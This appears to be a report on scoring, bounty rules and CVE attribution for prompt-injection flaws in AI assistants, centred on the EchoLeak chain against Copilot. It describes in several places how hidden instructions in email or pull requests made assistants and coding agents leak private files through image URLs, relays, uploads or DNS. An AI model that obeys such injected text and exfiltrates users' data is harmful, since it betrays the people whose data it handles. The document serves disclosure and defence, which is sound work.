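FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score, which most records show, depends on eight metrics. The scorer chooses a value for each metric from a short list, and most values correspond to a fixed number. Both Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored EchoLeak, and GCVE's copy of the record contains both sets of choices.

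| Metric | Meaning | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | Access the attacker needs beforehand | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
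| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into another security domain | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | Loss of trustworthy data | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | Loss of service | None (0) | None (0) |

Both used version 3.1 of the formula. Microsoft's choices give 9.3 in four steps:

1. Combine the three losses: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
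2. Convert that into an impact sub-score, using the equation for changed scope: 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717.
3. Multiply the first four metrics to get exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
4. Add the two and multiply by 1.08, again because the scope changed: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which the formula always rounds up, to 9.3.

When scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies the combined loss by 6.42 and leaves out the 1.08 multiplier. NVD's choices give 6.42 × 0.56 + 3.887 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. The two scores differ only because of scope and integrity. Changing only the scope would raise NVD's score to 8.6, and adding only a low integrity loss would raise it to 8.2.

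### Which score is better

Scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. An authority is any mechanism that decides who may access what, such as an operating system or a sandbox. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* has some examples that support Microsoft's scoring and others that support NVD's. A flaw in a web application changes scope if it affects visitors' browsers, as URL redirection does, and EchoLeak used the employee's browser to request the image. But SQL injection doesn't usually change scope if the application and its database share credentials, and Copilot read the company's files with the employee's own access rights.

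The SQL example seems closer, because the browser only carried the data, and the exposed data was mail and files that Copilot was already allowed to read. On integrity, Microsoft's choice looks better, because the attacker controlled part of the answer and kept the malicious email out of its sources. Unchanged scope with a low integrity loss gives 8.2, which is high but not critical.

Microsoft has not always chosen changed scope for Copilot. *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), the security research firm STAR Labs' copy of the data on a later Copilot leak, lists the same base metric values and 9.3 score as EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) covers a leak in Copilot's Business Chat, with unchanged scope, no integrity loss and a score of 7.5. The two flaws may differ, but outsiders can't tell because the second record doesn't describe the attack.

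Microsoft and NVD both assumed that EchoLeak needed no user interaction, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question. FIRST defines "none" for the user interaction metric to mean that an attacker can exploit the flaw without interaction from any user. Counting the question as interaction would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. It would also give the zero-click chain the same score as the one-click chain, because CVSS 3.1 has only one value for all user interaction.

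Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, would handle this better. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) splits user interaction into "passive", for limited and involuntary involvement, and "active", for specific, conscious steps. Asking Copilot an ordinary question looks passive, and clicking the attacker's hyperlink looks active. Version 4.0 also replaces scope with separate impacts on the vulnerable system and on any subsequent system. An analyst would still have to decide whether the employee's mailbox belongs to Copilot, but readers could see the decision. Scores can't be calculated by hand with a short formula, because FIRST derived them from experts' rankings of 270 groups of metric combinations.

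Even the CVSS 3.1 formula only approximates expert judgement. FIRST accepted errors of up to half a point when fitting it, and notes that a combination experts would call "high" may score from 6.6 to 9.3. EchoLeak scored 9.3, the top of that range.

### FIRST's guidance on chains

FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual vulnerabilities. Both user guides also give guidance on scoring attacks that combine several, but chaining is not a formal metric. An analyst who scores a chain should list each vulnerability with its own score, along with the score for the whole chain. To get the chain's score, the analyst may combine the least restrictive exploitability values with the most serious impact values.

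In FIRST's example, vulnerability A gives full control of a machine to anyone who has an ordinary account on it. Vulnerability B lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user cooperates. B gives the attacker the account that A requires, so the chain combines B's remote access with A's full control. Under the 3.1 formula, A scores 7.8, B scores 6.3 and the chain scores 8.8.

This works because A is already serious. In the EchoLeak chain, the serious loss was the theft of confidential data, which happened when Copilot retrieved private files and the model wrote them into an address. Neither step would normally have its own CVE Record, so neither would have a score to combine.

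### The filter gap and the relay alone

FIRST tells analysts to count only harm they are confident an attacker can achieve. Its example is a web server that reveals the administrator's password. If nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a login prompt, the analyst scores the password's disclosure but not the control it might give. This gives a score of 7.5, using the same metric values that NVD chose for EchoLeak.

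Applying this to the hyperlink filter requires an assumption about how an attacker's address gets into an answer. Suppose a stranger's email contains a reference-style hyperlink to a phishing page, and Copilot quotes it without following any hidden instructions. The filter misses the hyperlink, and the employee clicks it. The attacker has altered the answer slightly but learned nothing. With network access, low complexity, user interaction, changed scope and a low integrity loss, the score is 4.7, or 4.3 if the scope is unchanged, and both scores are medium.

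If anyone can make the Teams service fetch an outside image, and the address carries no private data, the relay scores zero on its own. The attacker's server receives a request, but nobody loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the formula sets the score to zero whenever the impact sub-score is zero or less, however easy the attack is. Reddy and Gujral classified the relay as server-side request forgery, which can be serious when it reaches a company's internal systems. If the Teams service had also leaked a little internal information, the relay would score 5.8 with changed scope, but none of the published accounts of EchoLeak reports such a leak.

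Combined by FIRST's method, these two have the relay's lack of user interaction, the filter's low integrity loss, and changed scope. The combined score is 5.8, which is 3.5 points below Microsoft's score for the same attack.

| What is scored | Assumption | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | Microsoft's choices | 9.3 | Critical |
| Whole chain | NVD's choices | 7.5 | High |
| Filter gap, if the model obeys the attacker | Microsoft's choices, plus a click | 8.2 | High |
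| Filter gap, if the model obeys the attacker | NVD's choices, plus a click | 6.5 | Medium |
| Filter gap alone | Copilot quotes a phishing hyperlink | 4.7 | Medium |
| Relay alone | The address carries no private data | 0.0 | None |
| Filter gap and relay, combined from their own scores | FIRST's method for chains | 5.8 | Medium |

The third and fourth rows, which cover Aim's one-click chain, are probably a fairer measure of the filter gap than 4.7. Microsoft built the filter for cases in which the model writes an address it shouldn't, so it makes little sense to score the filter as if that never happened. FIRST advises analysts who score a software library without knowing which programs use it to assume the reasonable worst case and state the assumption, which supports this approach.

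The same argument doesn't work for the Teams service, because its purpose is to fetch outside images. It works better for Copilot's content security policy, which was supposed to block images from unknown sites but allowed a service that could fetch them. However, scoring the policy on the assumption that the email, the model and the filter have all failed gives 9.3 again. An analyst can get almost any score for a stage by changing how much of the chain they assume has already succeeded, so a stage score isn't much use unless the analyst states that assumption.

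The agent's compliance with the hidden instructions could also be scored separately. Assuming unchanged scope in both cases, an attack that only corrupts a summary causes a low integrity loss and scores 5.3, while one that changes a supplier's bank details causes a high integrity loss and scores 7.5, even though no data has leaked.

### Patch priority

For a service like Copilot, the published score comes too late to affect patching. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, the advisory for SearchLeak, states that customers don't need to do anything, as EchoLeak's advisory did. Customers have no patch to install, whether the score is 9.3 or 4.7.

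Other ratings have the same problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded in June 2025 that nobody was known to have exploited EchoLeak, that attackers could automate it and that its technical impact was total. GCVE's copy of the record also includes a forecast, which on 16 November 2026 gave a 7.2% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw within 30 days. That was higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak eighteen months earlier. STAR Labs lists a 0.5% chance for CVE-2025-59252, which has the same base scores as EchoLeak. EchoLeak's publicity may explain some of the gap.

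Scores matter more inside the vendor, before the fix. If Aim had sent the filter gap to the Copilot team and the relay to the Teams team as unrelated reports, the Teams team would have received a report of a service working as intended, with a score of zero, and would have had no reason to change anything. A report of the whole chain lets both teams see what their parts make possible.

Scores also matter for software that customers install themselves. A company that fixes critical flaws first would act on a 9.3 immediately, but might leave a 4.7 for months. Some thresholds are stricter. According to FIRST's 3.1 guide, merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scored 4.0 or higher. A merchant with the filter gap would still fail that test, but one with only the relay would pass.

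FIRST warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adding data on threats and on the company's own systems to move from worst-case severity to an estimate of risk. Microsoft's adjustments for EchoLeak, which reflect an official fix and no known exploit code, would lower its score from 9.3 to 8.1. For a chain, a company would also need to know which stages are present in its own set-up, which it can't learn from a one-sentence record like EchoLeak's.

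### Incentives to split or merge

A researcher whose bounty depends on severity will usually earn more by reporting the whole chain. If the programme pays per flaw, splitting the chain might earn more, although the relay would probably earn nothing alone. In either case, a report is more useful if it includes all eight choices, not just the score. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Erick Galinkin of Nvidia warned that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, particularly when a model produces a score directly. Models may do better when they assess each metric against defined criteria. For a chain like EchoLeak, scope and user interaction are the first metrics to check because they changed the score most.

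A vendor may prefer to merge a chain into one record, even with a critical score, or to split it by stage into more records with lower scores. When the chain is split, a stage with no impact may not qualify for a CVE ID. If Microsoft had recorded only the filter gap and assumed that the model never obeys an attacker, EchoLeak would have been recorded publicly as a single medium-severity flaw. Microsoft instead merged the stages and published the highest of the scores considered here, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to downplay the flaw.

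Splitting a chain by exit doesn't lower the scores in the same way. Each of Microsoft's three ReLeak IDs covers a complete theft, from the email to a different way out, so an analyst can count the stolen data when scoring each one.

A CNA can split a chain by stage without hiding its severity, because a CVE Record can state the scenario to which a score applies. EchoLeak's record has one score, with the scenario "GENERAL". A CNA could instead publish separate records for the filter and the image policy, each with one score for the flaw alone and another for the full chain. This would follow FIRST's advice to list the individual scores beside the chained one, and security teams could see from the scenarios that the two critical scores describe a single attack.

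NIST no longer routinely adds its own scores, so fewer outsiders check the vendor's assumptions, although anyone can request a score by email. Without such a request, a reader of a newer Copilot record may see only Microsoft's score, and would have to work through the metrics to learn that a different view of scope could lower it from critical to high.

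## Bug bounty rules that demand impact beyond prompt injection

Severity ratings also affect how much a company pays researchers. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have bounty programmes that cover their AI products and pay for what an attacker achieves with an injection. A researcher who shows only that an assistant obeyed a hidden instruction will usually earn nothing.

### The four programmes

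Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for reports on AI products, but its security managers admitted the scope hadn't always been clear. The new programme has eight categories. The most serious, S1, covers rogue actions, which are attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. Another covers exfiltration of sensitive data. Google pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty, and pays most for flagship products such as Search and the Gemini apps.

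Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the product's feedback feature, where they earn no bounty. Its earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful or false content that people generated in their own session. That ruled out most direct injection, in which the user types the hostile instructions. An injection counted if the victim couldn't see it and it changed their account or assets, or if it reached a tool whose responses fed into decisions that directly affected victims.

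Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of Copilot and pays between $250 and $30,000. It excludes attempts to extract the system prompt and injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Microsoft rates other injections by their result. An injection is rated "critical" if, without any user interaction, it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. If the user has to click something, the rating drops one level to "important". An injection that only influences Copilot's answer gets neither rating, and Microsoft assesses problems with content separately.

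The payment also depends on how Microsoft classifies the flaw. The table shows the most it offers for a high-quality report on consumer Copilot.

| Classification | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Server-side request forgery | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 |

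A chain like EchoLeak could fit the first three rows because the model obeyed an attacker, private data leaked, and a Microsoft server fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft pays only the highest award a report qualifies for, so a researcher who identifies the server as a relay might earn more than twice as much as one who describes the same theft as a prompt injection.

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had a separate bounty programme from 17 February to 18 March 2026. The programme was open only to participants in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event and offered up to $8,000 for a critical information disclosure. At other times, researchers can receive Microsoft's standard award, which its *Bounty Program Guidelines* list as $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw and $2,500 for an important one, unless another Microsoft cloud programme pays more.

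During the 2025 event, Microsoft doubled its Copilot awards for injections that stole a user's data without any interaction. The event began in March, while Microsoft was still working on Aim's report.

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and so are content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable effect on safety. Researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem if they also recommend steps to fix it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

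OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty pays up to $100,000, and staff can move reports between it and the safety programme. Typical payments are far lower. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reported that the first two safety awards averaged $500. Awards in the security programme averaged about $591 over the previous three months.

Anthropic's public bounty policy dates from 7 May 2026, when Anthropic closed its separate disclosure programme and directed researchers to the bounty. The bounty covers only flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, which have a separate email address. Researchers must provide a working proof of concept and should submit one vulnerability per report, unless they need a chain to demonstrate impact. The only amount the policy names is $100, which Anthropic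 may pay if a report leads it to document a risk or if a third party fixes the flaw.

### One finding, three reports

In this invented example, a researcher tests a mail assistant with two accounts of their own. They put a made-up payroll file in the victim account and send it an email with hidden instructions from the other. When the researcher asks for an inbox summary from the victim account, the assistant finds the payroll file and puts its contents in an image URL. The chat window then requests the image from the researcher's server.

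The researcher could report that the model obeys a hidden instruction, and show a summary ending with a word that the email told it to write. They could instead report that the assistant reads a private file, and show it opening the payroll file although nobody had asked for it. Or they could report that the file reaches their server, and include the server log.

The table gives the likely response if each company had made the assistant.

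| Company | "The model obeys a hidden instruction" | "It reads a private file" | "The file reaches my server" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Probably no award | Probably no award | In scope as exfiltration of sensitive data |
| Microsoft | No award, but it may review the content | Doubtful | Critical, up to $12,000 as information disclosure |
| OpenAI | Out of scope | Probably out of scope | In scope if it works at least half the time, up to $7,500 |
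| Anthropic | Probably out of scope as a model response | Probably out of scope, unless the assistant skipped a permission check | Should be in scope as a flaw in the product's code |

The file report is the hardest to judge. Nobody except the victim has seen the payroll file, and the victim is allowed to read it. The report could be critical under Microsoft's definition if searching somebody's files counts as a privileged action on their behalf, but Microsoft doesn't define a privileged action, and a mail assistant searches files all the time. The report would be much stronger if the product was supposed to ask before opening a file and didn't, because that would be a permission flaw, which the company could fix without changing the model.

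The result would also be different if the assistant had deleted the payroll file. An attacker would then have changed the victim's data, which is the kind of harm Google ranks highest, even though no data had leaked.

A report that shows a complete exploit chain can still be rejected. Johann Rehberger showed that Claude's code tool could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, which is equivalent to the server report. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic at first classified this as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, but later acknowledged the problem. That initial classification is hard to defend under Anthropic's current policy, because the upload depended on a network rule that Anthropic had written and could change.

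OpenAI's 50% rule could exclude some serious attacks too. An injection that works one time in ten is still dangerous if the attacker can send it to many people. The rule makes reports easier for staff to reproduce, but they could also reproduce an attack that succeeded 20 times in 200 attempts. As models improve, more of the remaining attacks will probably succeed less than half the time.

OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how many attempts a researcher should make, and the result of a small test can easily be wrong. If a test consists of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed at least five times in about 37% of tests. An attack with a true rate of 60% will succeed fewer than five times in about 17% of tests.

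### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how common such rules are across the industry. They compiled a list of 264 companies using product lists from the market analysis firm Gartner, covering nine AI categories. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found policies for 168. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

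The other 96 companies (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products in their policies.

The study's figures on particular flaws are based on far fewer cases. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of the 14 cases where a policy took a position on it (71%), and jailbreaking in three of 11 (27%). If each of the ten came from a different company, only about 4% of the 264 companies explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection. If a single company reversed its position, the 71% would move by seven points.

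Companies were more consistent about flaws they described by the harm. Unauthorised data access was in scope all nine times it appeared, and authorisation failures all eight times. The same theft might therefore have a better chance of being accepted if a researcher reports it as unauthorised data access than as prompt injection, much as in the three reports above.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

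- Proactive (46 companies): these companies address AI reports in their policies. Nine actively encourage them and give detailed guidance, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their ordinary bounty lists, and eight direct researchers to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- Silent (115 companies): these companies have a reporting channel but haven't updated their policies for AI.
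- Restrictive (103 companies): 96 have no channel at all, and seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

The restrictive label is misleading for most of that group. A start-up with no security contact may never have considered prompt injection, while Tripadvisor, one of the seven, specifically ruled out attacks on its AI systems. Companies that don't mention AI vulnerabilities in their policies may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no mention of them in its policy but had fixed a flaw in which a prompt injection led to code execution.

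Piao and colleagues collected policy changes up to August 2025, before Google launched its AI programme and OpenAI launched its safety bounty. They listed OpenAI among the eight companies with an unpaid channel, which is no longer accurate. They studied only the published terms, which may not predict which reports a company accepts.

### Whole chains and missing stages

A researcher who has found one stage of an exploit chain has a strong incentive to look for the rest. Under Microsoft's general terms, a vulnerability report without a working exploit may earn a partial bounty, and Microsoft may add to it if the researcher supplies one within 90 days. URL redirects, which can send data to sites that aren't on a trusted list, don't normally qualify for the Copilot programme unless the researcher combines them with another flaw into something more severe.

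Requiring researchers to demonstrate impact has advantages. A whole exploit chain shows each team why its component matters, and staff can check a server log much more quickly than an argument that somebody could probably steal data.

The disadvantage of these rules is that a researcher may keep an unfinished chain private. For example, a researcher might find that an assistant's address filter misses one way of writing a hyperlink, but the model ignores every injection they try. They could report the filter gap and perhaps earn nothing, or wait for a new model or feature that completes the chain. If they wait, the company doesn't learn about a gap it could fix immediately. Unreported findings leave no public record, so it's hard to know how often this happens.

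Less is lost when the unreported finding is only that the model followed an injected instruction. Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed, so it would learn little from another example unless the wording revealed a new type of attack. Reports about channels and permissions are more valuable because engineers can usually fix those problems. A bounty programme could pay a small amount for such reports without requiring a working injection, if the researcher showed which safeguard had failed.

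Anthropic forbids researchers to exfiltrate or retain any data they collect, yet a convincing report of a complete theft may need a file to arrive on the researcher's server. The sensible way to meet both requirements is to use invented data in test accounts, as in the payroll example. Microsoft's event rules permitted researchers to create such accounts to prove access to another user's data.

### When a second chain is a duplicate

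Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so how a programme defines "the same flaw" can matter as much as the flaw's severity. Suppose one researcher shows that an email can make an assistant leak data through an image, and another shows that a similar email can make it leak data through a web-fetch tool. Both attacks depend on the model following instructions in an untrusted email, but the company has to close two channels.

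Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities caused by "one underlying issue". If it treated the model's compliance as the underlying issue, the second researcher would get nothing, nor would anyone who later found another way out. If it treated the channel as the underlying issue, both researchers could be paid. The policy doesn't settle which applies, though the second interpretation fits a programme for flaws in infrastructure and code much better.

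Microsoft's rule is clearer. If the same vulnerability appears in several products or endpoints and needs separate fixes, Microsoft calls the cases variants and may pay up to ten awards. This is close to the CVE Program's test of whether vulnerabilities can be fixed independently. Under Microsoft's rule, the three ReLeak chains would not be duplicates merely because they begin the same way.

Under Google's earlier terms, a panel could treat one report as several bugs or give several closely related reports a single reward. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. A company could apply either rule to a report of a new theft that uses a familiar kind of injection.

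Companies also limit payments for flaws they already know about. Anthropic is working on a broader fix for attacks that get past Claude Code's request for permission to run a command. It still welcomes reports of these attacks, but says it will probably close them as duplicates if the fix will cover them. Rehberger's 2025 attack, which stole data through DNS lookups, relied on commands that ran without permission, so a similar report today might earn nothing. Anthropic has good reason not to pay repeatedly for one repair. But outsiders can't see exactly what the fix covers, and the policy gives no completion date, so they can't tell in advance whether a new finding is worth investigating.

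Microsoft excludes Copilot flaws if it is "actively investigating broad mitigations" for that type of vulnerability. Taken literally, this could exclude nearly every indirect injection, since Microsoft has worked on defences against them for years. Microsoft doubled awards in 2025, which suggests that it doesn't interpret the exclusion so broadly.

Microsoft's general terms are also inconsistent about flaws it has found itself. The eligibility criteria require a vulnerability that Microsoft didn't already know about, but in the questions and answers on the same page, Microsoft says the first eligible outside report can still earn an award if it knows of the issue internally and hasn't released a fix. Ayush Paul, who got nothing from Anthropic for the attack that spelled out a name in hyperlinks, might have been paid under a rule like the second. That rule seems fairer, because researchers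 can't check a company's private list of bugs before starting work.

### Noise and the lack of a fix

Companies have practical reasons to demand evidence of harm. People can reword an injection endlessly, and AI tools make it easy to write plausible reports about flaws that don't exist. Anthropic may choose to close theoretical reports written by AI. Microsoft's general terms, last updated on 20 November 2026, let it suspend people who submit many reports that no human has checked.

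A second reason is that a company may have nothing specific to repair. According to TechTarget, when OpenAI launched its first bounty programme in 2023, it said that model safety issues didn't fit because they were not discrete bugs. It accepted problems with prompts and responses only if they had a verifiable security impact on one of its services. OpenAI's 2026 safety programme relaxes this, but for problems outside its listed categories it still asks for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

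Piao and colleagues found that companies' published terms give several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies cited insufficient impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said they couldn't reproduce it reliably, and only two said they couldn't patch it.

These reasons are strongest for jailbreaks. Google has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first argument doesn't apply to indirect injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people, but the second may.

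Piao and colleagues suggest that such statements amount to an admission that companies are selling products with weaknesses they say they can't fix, at least not directly. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that paying for each example would help. If a company paid $500 for every email that made its assistant write a chosen word, it might spend a lot without learning how to make the model more resistant.

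Some companies do pay for failures of the model itself, under different conditions. OpenAI offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biological safety questions. Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). These jailbreaks may not have a discrete fix either, so the lack of one can't fully explain why ordinary programmes pay nothing when a model follows hidden instructions.

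A defined test and a high bar for success make these programmes workable. A company could do the same for indirect injection by inviting researchers to attack one assistant in a fixed set of tasks and paying for methods that work across most of them. The reports would then measure how easily the model follows injected instructions, which a bounty for individual thefts does not.

0DIN, a bounty programme that covers models from several companies, already pays for some partial findings. It offers $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safety guardrails, $100 for extracting a system prompt and up to $5,000 for injecting harmful or misleading material into the data a model reads or produces. It pays more for more serious flaws, for example $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. Researchers can therefore sell single stages of an exploit chain, though the low price for a jailbreak suggests that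 buyers don't consider most of them very valuable.

Researchers also complain about what happens after a company accepts a report. Aonan Guan put hostile instructions in GitHub pull request titles, issue descriptions and comments, and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent carried them out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the companies paid Guan and then kept quiet about the flaws. He had shown enough impact to earn a bounty, but the payments didn't alert the tools' users, and a team that runs one of the tools in its own GitHub workflow may need to update it.

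## Model provider or application builder: who answers for compliance

A team that uses one of the tools Guan attacked knows which company to ask for a fix. The responsible company is less clear when one company trains the model and another, the integrator, builds a product around it. If the product leaks data because the model followed instructions in a stranger's email, the integrator can blame the model. The model provider can answer that the integrator knew the model tended to do this and still gave it private files and a way to send them out.

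### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE Record should nearly always name the software around the model. It describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. The file has no logins, sessions or business logic, so the mistakes an engineer could find and patch are in the surrounding software.

According to NVIDIA, some CVEs proposed for models actually describe flaws in the software that serves them. Others describe tampered weights or poisoned datasets, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply chain checks. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or being susceptible to hostile inputs, which NVIDIA regards as a property of machine learning in general.

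NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model that a vulnerability ID would help users find and fix it. It expects both answers to be no in almost every case. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning of the training data, which can leave a hidden backdoor in a particular weight file. Users can identify that file and stop using it.

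NVIDIA compares this with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let the attacker's text into its queries.

The comparison with databases works well for exfiltration channels, because the integrator decides whether the chat window loads images. It works less well for compliance, because databases have parameterised queries and no model provider offers an equivalent. NVIDIA says the application should "detect or bound" hostile inputs. An integrator can bound what a model's output does, but detection fails against attackers who adapt. Most of NVIDIA's examples involve people attacking a model they can query themselves, so they don't cover an email that takes over someone else's assistant.

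The CVE Program's AI Working Group leans the same way as NVIDIA, since it holds that most issues arise in applications.

### The case for holding the provider responsible

Only the provider can change the weights, and if it improves the model, every product that uses it benefits.

Providers also treat resistance to injection as part of what they sell. They train models for it and publish attack success rates, which differ widely between models. This training bears on NVIDIA's question about intended function. OpenAI trained models to rank a developer's instructions above text returned by tools, so a model that follows instructions in that text over the developer's has failed at something OpenAI meant it to do.

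Roy Paz, a researcher at the browser security company LayerX, complained in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* that AI companies want deep access to users' data but don't see themselves as responsible for those users' security.

The weak point of this position is that the record would contain little useful information. A provider that reports a 1% attack success rate in a test hasn't promised that attacks will fail, so a successful attack doesn't contradict its report. The provider could recommend a newer model, but attackers sometimes get past that one too. If every model has the flaw, as NVIDIA argues, a security team learns little from a record of it.

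Rule 4.1.13 of the CVE Program allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities because circumstances outside a product have changed. Its examples include cryptographic algorithms that faster computers made insecure, and protocols that send plain text, which people once found acceptable. If most models came to resist injections reliably, a CNA could reasonably start to treat a model's failure to resist them as a vulnerability. Models aren't that reliable yet, since Gray Swan's adaptive attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario against the best of them.

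### Dividing the work by who can fix what

Paz wants a "shared responsibility" model that states who is responsible for each layer of an AI tool, like those that cloud computing companies already publish. For an AI assistant, the provider would train the model to resist injections and would report honestly how often it fails. The integrator would label messages correctly, limit the tools and close the exfiltration channels. Users and administrators would be responsible for settings that had been explained to them in the product.

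The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, has written rules of this kind. Its *Security Best Practices* requires programs that let a user add a local tool server with one click to show the exact command they are about to run in full, identify it as potentially dangerous, and wait for the user's approval. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Policy* accepts reports of injection bugs, login bypasses and leaked tokens in the project's official software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to add MCP to their programs. But it warns that the SDK's transport for local servers "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs servers at reduced privilege has to enforce the isolation themselves.

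The division of responsibility can shift when the software changes. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 moved security work onto developers. The new version has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, issues a handle, a piece of text that the assistant passes back each time. Kale warns that an injected instruction could expose the handle to an attacker, who could then use it as a credential.

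That is true only of a server that doesn't follow the project's guidance, which forbids treating possession of a handle as proof of identity and recommends tying each handle to a logged-in user. Tying a handle to a user protects only against an attacker who uses it from another account. It doesn't help if the attacker makes Dana's own assistant use the handle, because the request then comes from Dana's account.

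Dividing the work according to what each party can do seems the fairest of these positions, but it doesn't fully settle who answers for compliance, because some failures remain after the provider has done its part.

### Rule 4.2.14

The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or specification. It doesn't mention models, but it is the sharpest test available for this dispute. Under rule 4.2.14, what the CNA does depends on whether a secure way to use the other product exists:

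- If there is a secure way, the CNA must assign an ID to each product known to use it insecurely.
- If there is no secure way, the CNA must assign a single ID.
- If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate IDs to the insecure products.

Suppose Dana's assistant is built on another company's model, which sometimes follows injected text. The integrator could have limited the assistant to new mail and stopped the chat window from loading outside pictures. Those limits would have protected the alarm code even if the model was no better at spotting an attack. Because the model could be used securely, the ID belongs to Dana's assistant, and any other product that made the same choice gets its own ID.

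The answer changes if security includes the accuracy of the summary. Hidden text in a price list can make the model omit an invoice from the summary, and an integrator can't rule this out because the model has to read the price list to summarise it. On that reading, there is no secure way to use the model to summarise strangers' mail, so the rule calls for one ID.

It is hard to say what a CVE ID for a model's tendency to follow injected text would name. The CVE Program's examples of changes over time include CVE-2004-2761, which covers the MD5 algorithm rather than one company's program, so a record can describe a flawed method. But people could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, while integrators can't switch to a model that never follows injected text, because none is available.

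How narrowly the CNA describes the function also matters. A secure way to summarise one email is easy to find, but it is much harder to secure an assistant that reads strangers' mail, searches the whole archive and sends replies unsupervised, which may be what the customer paid for. CaMeL comes closest, but agents complete considerably fewer tasks with it.

A CNA that can't decide whether secure use is possible should give the insecure products separate IDs. When the doubt is about whether flaws can be fixed independently, the advice is the opposite, and the CNA should assign a single ID. In practice, the first rule favours NVIDIA's position, because the integrators get the records unless somebody shows that secure use is impossible.

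Other rules give the provider a say. If an integrator that is a CNA finds a vulnerability in a component it uses, rule 4.2.16.6 requires it to notify the component's supplier and, if that supplier is also a CNA, let it decide first whether to assign an ID. If Microsoft had attributed EchoLeak to GPT-4 and OpenAI were a CNA, OpenAI would have decided first. CNAs should accept a supplier's statement that its product has a vulnerability, but they need not accept a denial, and anyone may dispute the outcome.

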